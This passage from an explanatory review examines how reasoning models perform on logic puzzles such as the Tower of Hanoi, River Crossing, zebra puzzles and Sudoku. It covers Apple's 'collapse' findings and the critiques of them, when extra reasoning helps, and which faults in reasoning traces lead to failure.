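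Apple's results fit that explanation fairly well. If one move in 100 were wrong, the first error would come at around move 100 on average, and the compounding formula p^L would give a success rate of 28 percent at 7 disks, 8 percent at 8 and practically zero at 10. Khan and colleagues rightly criticized Apple for not comparing its results with any such baseline. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks when it had got past move 100 with 10, because the first error should come at about the same place for both.

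Apple tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. It collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9, so sampling had helped slightly, and unlucky draws did not cause the collapse. Accumulating errors remain a possible cause because they can occur without randomness.

### River Crossing puzzles that nobody can solve

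Lawsen's strongest objection concerned River Crossing. Apple had used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs, and with that boat nobody can bring six or more pairs across without breaking the safety rule. Models had therefore scored zero for failing to do the impossible. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state the full condition. A puzzle with *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people has a solution if *k* is at least 4, or if

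N ≤ 2k − 1

Apple accepted the point and dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. It replied that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in just 11 trips with a two-person boat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move on about the fourth trip.

Output limits and accumulated slips explain this result worst. A model with a constant error rate would have to get about one move in four wrong to solve only one 11-move puzzle in 25. An error rate that high is a failure to apply the rule, and a transcript in Apple's appendix shows an example. In a puzzle with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected several legal trips as violations of the safety rule. It then proposed five trips, the third of which left the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was on the other bank. The model checked its work, wrote that no actor had ever been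 left with a rival agent, and submitted the list. The standard prompt for this puzzle includes a correct five-trip solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested it only on solvable puzzles, running each one ten times. It had little difficulty with two-person boats, the setting of Apple's 11-move failure. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 trips. It did worst, and reasoned longest, on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

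The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because a four-person boat allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair comes back, repeating until everyone is over, which takes 197 trips for 100 pairs. Each actor stays with their own agent, so no trip can break the safety rule. A three-person boat fits only one complete pair, so the same routine makes no progress, and the model has to check who is left with whom after each trip. Still, the result shows that the collapse at three pairs was a property of the models Apple tested and not of reasoning models in general.

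### Long solutions and hard puzzles

Apple measured difficulty by the number of moves in the shortest solution. Lawsen objected that a long solution can be easy to find. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, however many disks there are. In Blocks World, the number of possible moves grows with the puzzle's size, and finding the shortest solution is computationally hard.

In Apple's experiments, models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples with more than a few people are rare on the web. They say they use puzzle size to track a model's performance within one type of puzzle, not to compare different types. A later analysis, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, counts the number of available actions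 as a source of difficulty, along with solution length and how much of the state a player must inspect.

Checker Jumping adds a further difficulty because checkers can't move back, whereas any legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can be undone. With two checkers of each colour and the empty cell in the middle, the inner red checker can slide forward and the outer one can slide in behind it. Both moves are legal, but they leave the empty cell at the far left, where no checker can reach it, so the puzzle can no longer be solved. A model can therefore fail a 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle without making an illegal move, and a low score there is weaker evidence of rule-breaking than a low score on the Tower of Hanoi.

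Lawsen also noted that Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves although the simulator accepted any valid sequence, so the models may have been attempting a harder task than the one Apple graded. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum", but its main text still describes the goal as finding the minimum sequence.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but acknowledged in a footnote that he had run too few trials for proper statistics.

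The result is easy to believe, but it doesn't show whether a model can work through the moves itself. The same few lines of recursion solve the puzzle for any number of disks and appear in many textbooks, so writing them shows that a model knows the method. When the program runs, an interpreter makes the moves and tracks the disks, and tracking the disks is what the models in Apple's test did badly. Shojaee and colleagues similarly reply that allowing tools would reveal nothing about a model's ability to carry out steps itself.

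Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, took the opposite view in a post that The Decoder reported. He asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when people use it with a code interpreter. Chan is right if the goal is just to solve the puzzle, but Apple's restriction is the right one for testing whether longer reasoning produces legal moves.

Khan and colleagues tested how access to tools affects performance. Without tools, o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and in some conversations its answer was that this solvable puzzle was logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved puzzles of up to five pairs, typically by writing a standard search program.

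GPT-4o and o4-mini got different results with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, where a full search takes too long. GPT-4o wrote a plausible but faulty method, ran it and submitted a complete but invalid solution. The researchers found the error with their own simulator. o4-mini also began with a faulty method, but it simulated the result, detected the failure and switched to moving people in pairs, which worked. A handful of conversations can't establish success rates, but GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can submit illegal trips even when it has a tool that could check every one, because nothing requires it to run the check.

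### Why models reason less on the largest puzzles

In Apple's experiments, the models wrote more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to write fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed. They did so even though most runs were far below the 64,000-token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues call this a "fundamental" limit on how such models scale.

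Estermann and Wattenhofer had reported something similar in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (March 2025), using a grid puzzle called Tents. The player puts a tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch, even diagonally, and each row and column has a given number of tents. A known algorithm solves it in time proportional to the size of the grid. None of the four models they tested, which included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, solved a grid of more than 100 cells. On the puzzles they solved, o3-mini and R1 used tokens roughly in proportion to the number of cells. o3-mini's reasoning was longest at around 100 cells and shorter on larger grids, a pattern the other models did not show.

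In the same study, o3-mini solved larger grids at high reasoning effort than at the lower settings, up to 10 by 10. At high effort, it also spent more tokens on small grids that it could already solve. More reasoning thus raised the limit on grid size but did not remove it.

Critics offered more ordinary explanations for the drop. Chan called it good judgement to stop working through thousands of error-prone steps by hand. The economist Kevin Bryan, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, argued that developers train models to limit how much they reason, so a model gives a rough answer to a very long problem, as a person would if they had five minutes to do an hour's work. Apple's data cannot distinguish these explanations from a fundamental limit, because the team didn't make the models continue after they stopped.

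Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that, on hard mathematics problems, some models still write less as difficulty rises. In failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,300 to 19,900. However, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning in Blocks World grew in step with the complexity of the plan.

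When DeepSeek V3.2 explicitly gave up on a spatial puzzle in *TopoBench* (2026), it did so after a long attempt. Those runs averaged about 42,400 tokens, compared with 34,600 for other failures and 21,800 for correct answers, and none was shorter than 22,000. Harder puzzles led the model both to give up more often and to reason for longer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of giving up from that of difficulty.

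The drop in reasoning effort is therefore specific to certain models and tasks. Whatever causes it, raising the token limit cannot help a model that already stops long before reaching the limit.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported testing models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Their results followed the same general pattern as Apple's, with high accuracy on small puzzles and an abrupt fall, often of more than 50 percent, past a size that depended on the puzzle. They also found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy.

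Their definition of collapse needs some care, though. They place the threshold at the size where accuracy falls most steeply:

λ* = arg max |dAcc(λ)/dλ|

Here λ is the puzzle's size and Acc is the success rate. Any falling curve has a steepest point, so this formula gives a "collapse threshold" even for a model whose success rate falls gradually. Evidence of an abrupt fall must come from the steepness of the curve at that point.

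Pushkin and Abbé show how much the puzzle sizes that models can solve have changed. In March 2026 they tested GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort, along with two open-weight models. The prompt contained the optimal strategy, and no model could use tools. The researchers split each puzzle into single moves, so each call gave the model only the current position and asked for one move and the resulting position. When repeated answers disagreed, their method, LEAD, had the model write out eight moves ahead and then took a vote.

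On Checker Jumping, GPT-5.2 with this method solved every run with up to 16 checkers of each colour, and 80 percent of runs with 17, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves. But this test used a newer model, a prompt that gave a real strategy instead of a search procedure, and many separate calls instead of one long chain of reasoning. The calls were short, so the improvement can't be credited to longer reasoning.

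The remaining errors were spread unevenly. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on any single move. Voting among repeated answers can correct errors this infrequent, which is why Meyerson and colleagues (2025) could complete a run of more than a million moves. On Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time in a few positions. The difficult positions were mostly different for each model, so they are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

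### Which findings survived

Apple's narrow result has held up. The reasoning models of early 2025 made illegal moves in short, solvable puzzles while most of their token budget was unused, even when they were given the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi. The stepwise replication suggests the same for a stronger model. The River Crossing scores for six or more pairs have not held up, and the Checker Jumping version of the algorithm test is weak evidence.

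The claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning goes beyond the evidence. Small errors can add up to produce the Tower of Hanoi collapse, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame the River Crossing failure within months. The puzzle sizes in Apple's results are best read as a record of what certain models could do in the first half of 2025.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five trips with two pairs show that extra reasoning tokens don't guarantee that the model obeys the rules, even on a puzzle small enough to check by hand. GPT-5.2's perfect scores don't settle whether that model always obeys them, since 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 percent.

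## On which puzzles does more reasoning help?

Extra reasoning helps a great deal on some puzzles and hardly at all on others, and studies disagree partly because they measure the effect differently. Some researchers run the same model on the same puzzles at several levels of reasoning effort, so a clear change in the score is an effect of the setting. Others count the tokens a model wrote and compare long runs with short ones. That comparison is unreliable because models tend to write more on harder puzzles, so the longest runs can score worst even if every extra token helped.

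In two studies from late 2026, the two methods gave opposite impressions. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested models on operating a computer, which is not a puzzle but shows the problem clearly. Across ten models, those that wrote more reasoning tokens passed fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.70. Yet raising each model's effort from low to high improved five models, left four about the same and made one worse. That model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, kept looping until it ran out of permitted steps.

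*TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models at medium effort on interactive CAPTCHAs, the small visual tests that websites use to keep out bots. Models that thought more again tended to succeed less often. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, wrote 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 wrote 24,015 and succeeded on 32 percent of tasks. But when *TuringSpace* reran four models at every effort level, more effort helped some of them, so the comparison between models doesn't show that Kimi K3 would improve by thinking less.

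### When researchers set the effort

Reasoning helps most on mazes. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes to solve. GPT-5.4 solved 12 with no reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. GPT-5.5 solved 15, 92 and 96 at the same settings, and at medium effort it was the first model in the test to solve all 16 mazes in the hard group. Nearly all of the improvement came from going from no reasoning to low effort.

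The Claude models solved between 2 and 6 of the same mazes whatever the setting, so more reasoning helps only some models solve mazes. The Claude models may have misread the pictures, and more searching doesn't help a model that has put the walls in the wrong place.

*Codoku* (2026) found a more modest gain on puzzles about computer programs, in which checksums constrain the answer much as rows and columns do in Sudoku. The researchers tested GPT 5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, on 54 large puzzles. When they doubled its limits on time, cost and requests, it solved eight more. When they raised its reasoning effort to the "xhigh" setting, it solved eleven more, but it still ran out of time on 23 puzzles.

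Reasoning made almost no difference on mazes with switches. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reported that extended thinking raised the number of solved mazes from 27 to 30 out of 45, which could easily be chance. To solve these mazes, a model had to work out what a switch does. The paper argues that a model that has never flipped the switch can't make up for it by thinking longer about the mazes it has already seen. Claude also thought less after a move that changed nothing, when it most needed to think, than after a move that made progress (a median of 234 tokens versus 579).

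### Logic-grid puzzles

A logic-grid puzzle, also called a zebra puzzle, describes a row of houses whose residents differ in name, drink, hobby and so on. A list of clues, for instance that the tea drinker lives next to the musician, leaves exactly one way to fill in the grid. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 of these puzzles, with two to six houses and two to six attributes. With *N* houses and *M* attributes, the number of possible grids before one reads the clues is

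(N!)^M

This search space ranges from 4 grids for the smallest puzzles to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest. A model had to fill in every cell correctly to get credit. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in early 2025.

| Search space | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, vote of 32 | GPT-4o, best of 128 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 80.0 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 19.6 | 34.3 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
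| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 2.5 | 7.0 | 49.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| Over 10¹⁰ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 28.5 | 42.5 |
| All puzzles | 31.7 | 38.0 | 69.1 | 78.7 | 81.0 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, had their biggest advantage on the middle two size groups. GPT-4o solved most of the smallest puzzles without long reasoning, and even o1 failed on more than half of the largest. The figures for o1 slightly overstate its performance because the team ran it three times and kept the best result. The advantage also can't be attributed to longer reasoning alone, since o1 and GPT-4o differ in their training.

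To measure difficulty more directly, Lin's team counted how often Z3, a standard logic solver, ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack. Straightforward deduction is usually enough to solve a puzzle with no such conflicts, but one with many requires making guesses and retracting them. An early version of o1, o1-preview, averaged about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o. It used roughly 400 tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its reasoning stopped getting longer past about 30.

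Lin and colleagues suggest that o1-preview had reached its maximum reasoning capacity. They may be right, but they never set its reasoning budget, so their data can't show what a longer trace would have achieved. They also found that o1-preview wrote more when it was wrong than when it was right, as one would expect if it reasoned longer about harder puzzles.

Extra sampling helped GPT-4o less than the "best of 128" column suggests. That column counts a puzzle as solved if any of 128 answers was right, and checking this requires an answer key. Without the key, majority voting reached 38.0 percent with 32 answers and 37.6 percent with 128. Using a separate scoring model to choose the answer reached 33.9 percent. Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its own answer raised its score from 31.7 to 33.0 percent, and asking again lowered it to 32.1. The right grid was often among the samples, but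 these methods could seldom pick it out. A program that tests each grid against the clues could have identified it, because only one grid satisfies them all.

### Setting the length and letting the model choose it

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used zebra puzzles to compare set and natural reasoning lengths in the same nine models. Their 200 puzzles had grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8. They estimated that a model that made no wrong turns could solve even the largest in about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token limit.

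In the first test, they told the Claude and open-weight models to use all of a stated number of thinking tokens, and they ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini became more accurate as the token budget or effort level increased. The accuracy of the other five models, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, rose and fell without a clear trend. These settings changed the actual length of the reasoning only moderately.

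In the second test, the researchers left the length of each answer up to the model. They collected five answers to each puzzle, sorted them from shortest to longest, and then compared the shortest answers to all the puzzles with the second shortest, and so on. All nine models did worse in their longer answers, including the four that had improved with a larger budget.

Sorting answers within each puzzle removes the difference between easy and hard puzzles, but not the difference between good and bad runs. Suppose that in half its runs on a puzzle, a model spots the key deduction early, finishes in 3,000 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time. In the other half it misses the deduction, uses 12,000 tokens and is right 50 percent of the time. The extra tokens helped even though the long runs were less accurate, because if a researcher had stopped those runs at 3,000 tokens, the model would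 have had to guess and might have been right only 10 percent of the time.

The traces are consistent with this explanation. In the shortest ones, the models tracked the clues systematically. In the longest, they tried one hypothesis after another and second-guessed deductions they had already made. Gema and colleagues take this as evidence that long reasoning distracts the models, which could also be true. Their data cannot establish whether long reasoning made the models lose track of the puzzle or whether they reasoned longer because they had already lost track.

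Oddly, models gained from a larger budget more often on the 8 by 8 grids than on smaller ones. o3, for example, had no clear trend on most sizes but improved on 8 by 8. This may be because the smaller puzzles contained irrelevant clues and the 8 by 8 puzzles did not. Irrelevant material can make longer reasoning reduce accuracy. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4 counted two objects almost perfectly with no reasoning, but with mathematical distractions in the question, its accuracy dropped to between 85 and 90 percent as its budget grew. The researchers set the budget in the counting test, so that drop is much better evidence that longer reasoning does harm than the zebra result is.

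The zebra puzzle results for individual models should be treated with caution. The main text describes DeepSeek-R1 as clearly declining under set budgets, but the summary table and appendix describe its results as noisy or flat. The accounts of o3 conflict similarly. The prompt's wording also affected o3-mini, which got better with more reasoning under the original prompt but worse when the prompt added that it need not use its whole budget.

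A token budget can also be too small for a fair test. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) allowed models 4,096 output tokens per call on most of its zebra puzzles, and models tuned to follow instructions beat their thinking counterparts. o1-preview averaged over 5,000 tokens on ZebraLogic, so the limit probably cut off many of the thinking models before they reached an answer.

### An instruction to reason step by step

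One can also ask for more reasoning in the prompt. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, tested this on puzzles about dates. For example, a model might have to find every date that falls in the 1990s, in a leap year, and on the last day of February. Two dates qualify, 29 February 1992 and 29 February 1996. If Bill Clinton must also have been president on that date, only the second qualifies. A model gets credit only if it gives the exact set of dates.

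The last constraint is implicit, because the solver has to know when Clinton held office. Wang and Dong wrote a second version of each of their 600 puzzles that gave such dates explicitly. They then added an eleven-step procedure to the prompt, telling the model to list the constraints, generate candidate dates, test each one and check that it had missed none.

The procedure lowered the scores of GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models on both the implicit and the explicit puzzles. GPT-5 fell from 55.3 to 47.3 percent on the implicit puzzles and from 84.7 to 77.7 percent on the explicit ones, and GPT-4.1 lost about ten points on each version.

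This is good evidence that the added instructions did some harm, but how much is uncertain. When Wang and Dong kept the original prompt and generated 600 new puzzles, GPT-5's score changed by five points, to 50.1 percent. The experiment is also weak evidence about reasoning length, because the original prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning and Wang and Dong do not report whether the new instructions led the models to write more. They tested whether a generic procedure improves on the one a model would choose for itself, and in this experiment it did not.

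A better test of length in the same paper compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning raised its output from 737 to 7,862 tokens per puzzle and its score on the implicit puzzles from 30.5 to 36.7 percent. GPT-5 gained far more, 29 points, when the dates were spelled out. A model that can't recall when an event took place can't work out the date from the calendar, however long it reasons.

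### Nine puzzles and six models

Utsho and colleagues made the widest comparison of puzzle types, testing six models released in 2025 on nine puzzles, each at five or six difficulty levels. A program marked each answer as a pass, a failure or a "collapse", meaning the model gave no complete, readable solution within its token budget. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 percent of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70 percent, while nearly half of Kimi K2's tests ended in collapse.

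| Puzzle | Level where failures began | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Water Jug | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4; no model passed level 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
| Graph Coloring | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did best |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 | Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3 | GPT-5 Pro passed level 6 |
| River Crossing | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did best |
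| Checker Jumping | 2 | GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| Sudoku | 1 | GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed level 1 only |

In Graph Coloring, a player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The ninth puzzle, cryptarithmetic, replaces the digits of a sum with letters. Models did moderately to very well on it.

Utsho and colleagues conclude that models keep solving repetitive, recursive puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi longest, and fail early on puzzles with many interlocking constraints. Sudoku fits the claim about constraints well, but the claim about recursive puzzles is hard to reconcile with their results. All six models passed three levels of Water Jug but only two of the Tower of Hanoi, and GPT-5 Pro failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4 yet passed level 6 in Boolean satisfiability, a pure constraint puzzle. Levels are not comparable across puzzles,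 though, because the researchers chose them to represent similar increases in difficulty but did not measure whether they did.

The Rubik's Cube results probably have little to do with spatial reasoning. According to the paper's list of inputs, each prompt contained the sequence of turns that had scrambled the cube, so a model can solve it by listing those turns in reverse order, each in the opposite direction. That takes care but no search, which would explain why a famously difficult puzzle was among the easiest in the results.

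The amount of data is a bigger problem. The paper does not say how many puzzles each model attempted at each level, and its map of failures shows only one outcome for each model, puzzle and level. If that outcome comes from one attempt, the 80 percent for GPT-5 Pro rests on roughly 50 answers spread over nine puzzles. A model's result on a puzzle can then only switch from pass to fail, so its decline looks abrupt even if its true success rate falls gradually. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) used five instances of each of 21 grid puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. That is better, but the sample is still small, since a model that solves all five could have a true failure rate of up to 45 percent.

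The grading programs failed any malformed answer. This may have contributed to the early Sudoku failures, because models had to write the finished grid as a string of 81 characters. The programs were mostly strict about the rules too, but the published code for Checker Jumping doesn't fully check jumps. It tests only that the cell in between is occupied, not that it holds the other colour. A solution in which a red checker jumps over another red one would pass, so the scores on that puzzle may be slightly too high.

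Utsho's team counted tokens but kept the token limit the same at every level. They found that longer runs did not reliably do better, but this does not show that allowing more reasoning would not have helped. The limit may itself have caused some of the collapses on puzzles with very long answers.

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested eight models on drawing paths through grids under various rules, either in one answer or one step at a time. Working step by step used more than five times as many tokens, and letting the models backtrack used the most, but accuracy did not reliably rise with token use. When they could backtrack, the models tended to head for short, simple paths instead of exploring, which hurt the stronger models. A similar caveat applies here, because the format changed along with the token count. The result shows only that tokens used for interaction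 do not automatically go toward search.

### What predicts a gain

The better-controlled results suggest that reasoning helps most when each step of a puzzle depends on only a few earlier results, the model has learned a procedure that leads to the goal, and it can check a step using a small part of the state. Ordinary mazes meet all three conditions. The next move from any cell depends only on which neighbours are open and which the model has already visited, and computer science textbooks cover standard search methods. GPT-5.4's jump from 12 solved mazes to 85 is what one would expect if reasoning tokens gave it room to run such a search.

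Sudoku also has a known procedure, but each cell shares a row, column or block with 20 others, and a wrong guess may not cause a visible conflict until dozens of cells later. The model must then find the wrong guess and undo everything that followed from it. The conflict counts in ZebraLogic roughly measure this kind of work, and most models in that study struggled on puzzles with more than about 20 conflicts.

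Whether a puzzle has a known routine can matter more than its size. In the River Crossing experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, which allows a repeating pattern, but struggled with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. This advantage is limited in the Tower of Hanoi, where errors still add up over the long solutions even though the routine is simple and the rules are local.

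More reasoning most predictably stops helping when a model lacks information it needs. Thinking longer did little for the models that had not discovered what a switch does, and it cannot supply a forgotten historical date. It also adds little on puzzles that a model already solves without reasoning, such as the smallest logic grids for GPT-4o.

This pattern is a reasonable guide, but it has not been tested directly. Researchers chose these puzzles for other reasons, and puzzles that differ in one property usually differ in several. A proper test would change only one property, such as how far apart the related cells are, and run the same model at several reasoning budgets. The benefit of more reasoning also seems to depend on the model, since the Claude models' maze scores stayed flat.

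### Which of these puzzles are now largely solved?

o1's score of 81 percent on ZebraLogic, a set of logic grids, dates from early 2025, so it is little evidence of what current models can do. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* also uses ZebraExtreme, a set with larger puzzles, and allows 30,720 output tokens per call on it. GPT-5.5's results suggest that the maze pictures are nearly solved, at least for OpenAI's models.

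Models have improved fastest on Sudoku. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested general-purpose models on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each attempted 200 of them and solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54 percent of a sample of 50, writing about 51,000 tokens per puzzle at about a dollar each. With so few puzzles, its true rate could be between about 40 and 67 percent, but that is still a large improvement in six months. It also solved all 50 puzzles in a second set, called Snowflake, with fewer than 4,000 tokens each. On a set of hard mazes, it solved only 26 percent. Many of the wrong maze answers from the models tested in October had a row of 29 characters where the grid needed 30.

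More tokens might raise the Sudoku score further, because Claude Opus 5.5 hit its output limit on 14 of the 50 puzzles. Even if a higher limit let it solve all 14, its score would be 82 percent. Other failures were finished grids that broke the rules by repeating a digit in a row, column or block. GPT-6.1 Sol returned 12 of these grids, GPT-6 Astra returned 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 returned 3. Finding a repeated digit in a finished grid means checking nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks, which takes no search.

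## Where in the reasoning are the rules broken?

A score shows how often a model fails, but not where its reasoning went wrong. Four different faults can be found in the reasoning, and the pencil puzzle Bridges helps to distinguish them. The player joins numbered islands on a grid with horizontal and vertical bridges, at most two between any pair. Each island must have as many bridges as its number, no bridges may cross, and all the islands must be connected.

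- A model misreads the starting position if it places an island one column too far to the left.
- It loses track of the state if it draws a bridge and later reasons as though the bridge were not there.
- It forgets a rule if it draws a fourth bridge to an island marked 3.
- It commits early to a wrong branch if it draws a bridge that breaks no rule but belongs to no solution, and then builds on it for many moves.

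Longer reasoning has the best chance of fixing a wrong branch, because the model can go back and try another.

### A seven-disk solution that fails at move 23

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 44 automatically generated reasoning tasks, describes a case in which a model lost track of a puzzle's state. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, was given the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. According to the paper, its first 22 moves were correct. At move 23, it broke the rules by moving disk 5 from peg A to peg C, which held the smaller disk 3. It made 40 more moves without acknowledging the error, and at move 63 it said that all the disks were on peg C, although in a correct solution the largest disk doesn't move until move 64.

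Some details of this account contradict each other. After 22 correct moves, disk 5 is already on peg C, where it arrived at move 16, and disk 3 is on peg A. Either the position the paper prints for move 23 is wrong, or the first 22 moves were not all correct. Move 23 is illegal in both the printed position and the correct one. If the earlier moves were correct, the model failed to track disk 5's position and tried to move the disk from a peg it had already left.

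A version of the model trained for long reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, reportedly made 89 correct moves. It then checked whether its solution was optimal, used 2,400 tokens on three alternatives, and resumed with a wrong record of the pegs. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the extra reasoning made it lose track of the state. But the trace suggests that the record was already wrong, so the extra reasoning failed to correct the error but can't have caused it. After 89 correct moves, disk 4 is on peg A, and the largest disk has been on peg C since move 64. The model's move 90, which it wrote before it began to reconsider, takes disk 4 from peg B. The position it wrote down next still has the largest disk on peg A.

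Srivastava and colleagues also compared 500 failed runs of standard models with 500 failed runs of reasoning models. The standard models usually went wrong within the first few steps, while the reasoning models usually went wrong later. The reasoning models often tried to correct themselves, but only 12.4 percent of these attempts succeeded, and the rest introduced new errors. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out any run that a correction rescued, so this figure understates how often self-correction works.

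Another of their examples is closer to a forgotten rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to place ten queens on a 10-by-10 board so that none could attack another. In row 8, it noted that column 3 already held a queen, then declared column 3 the only safe choice and put a queen there. Srivastava and colleagues contrast this with GPT-5's board, which is also invalid, although they call it correct. The queens in row 4, column 2 and row 8, column 6 share a diagonal, as do two other pairs. The researchers missed these errors, and so did GPT-5, which they say checked all 45 pairs of queens at the end. These examples are therefore more useful as illustrations than as data.

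### Which faults are common, and which do harm?

Counting faults doesn't show which of them cause failures. In March 2026, the *TopoBench* team both counted faults and tested their effects. Besides Bridges, they used five other grid puzzles:

- Flow Free, where the player joins matching letters with paths that fill the grid;
- Galaxies, where the player divides the grid into regions that look the same when rotated half a turn;
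- Undead, where the player places monsters so that the number visible along each line of sight, sometimes by way of mirrors, matches a clue;
- Pattern, where the player fills cells to match the run lengths given for each row and column;
- Loopy, where the player draws a single closed loop.

The test had 900 puzzles, 50 of each type at each of three difficulty levels. The nine models tested could use up to 100,000 tokens per puzzle but could not run code. GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort did best, solving 71% of the easy puzzles, 44% of the medium ones and 24% of the hard ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the best open-weight model, solved 10% of the hard ones. The two closed models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were their developers' smaller, cheaper versions, so these scores don't measure what the strongest models of the time could do.

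The team counted the faults by having GPT-5-mini read 750 of DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning traces and give each up to three of eleven labels. DeepSeek explicitly gave up in 76 percent of the 455 traces that ended in a wrong answer. The team treats giving up as a symptom of reasoning that had already gone wrong.

To measure harm, the team gave DeepSeek V3.2 roughly the first 15 percent of a correct solution and asked it to finish the puzzle. It then repeated the test with an error inserted into that opening:

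- For an early wrong branch, it replaced the opening with moves that went wrong from the first step but did not yet break an obvious rule.
- For a forgotten rule, it added one violation at the last step, such as a bridge too many, and updated the grid to match.
- For a lost state, it changed one bridge cell in each of the last three grids and left the list of moves intact.
- For repeated reasoning, it added two rounds of following a wrong path and backing out.

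Each condition had 300 Bridges and 300 Undead puzzles. With a correct opening, the model solved 66.2 percent of the Bridges puzzles and 44.7 percent of the Undead ones. The table shows how common each fault was in failed traces and how many percentage points it lowered the solve rate when inserted.

| Fault | Share of failed traces | Effect on Bridges | Effect on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early wrong branch | 32% | −20.8 | −11.3 |
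| Forgotten rule | 4% | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Lost state | 18% | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Repeated reasoning | 33% | −4.0 | −5.7 |

Forgotten rules were rare in every breakdown, at 2 to 7 percent of traces, but each one led to a drop of about 11 points. The team suggests they are so harmful because they create no inconsistency. When a grid disagrees with the list of moves, the model can detect the error by comparing them. After a forgotten rule, the grid and the moves agree, so only a check against the rules reveals the violation. This explanation fits the Bridges results, but on Undead, losing track of the state did just as much harm.

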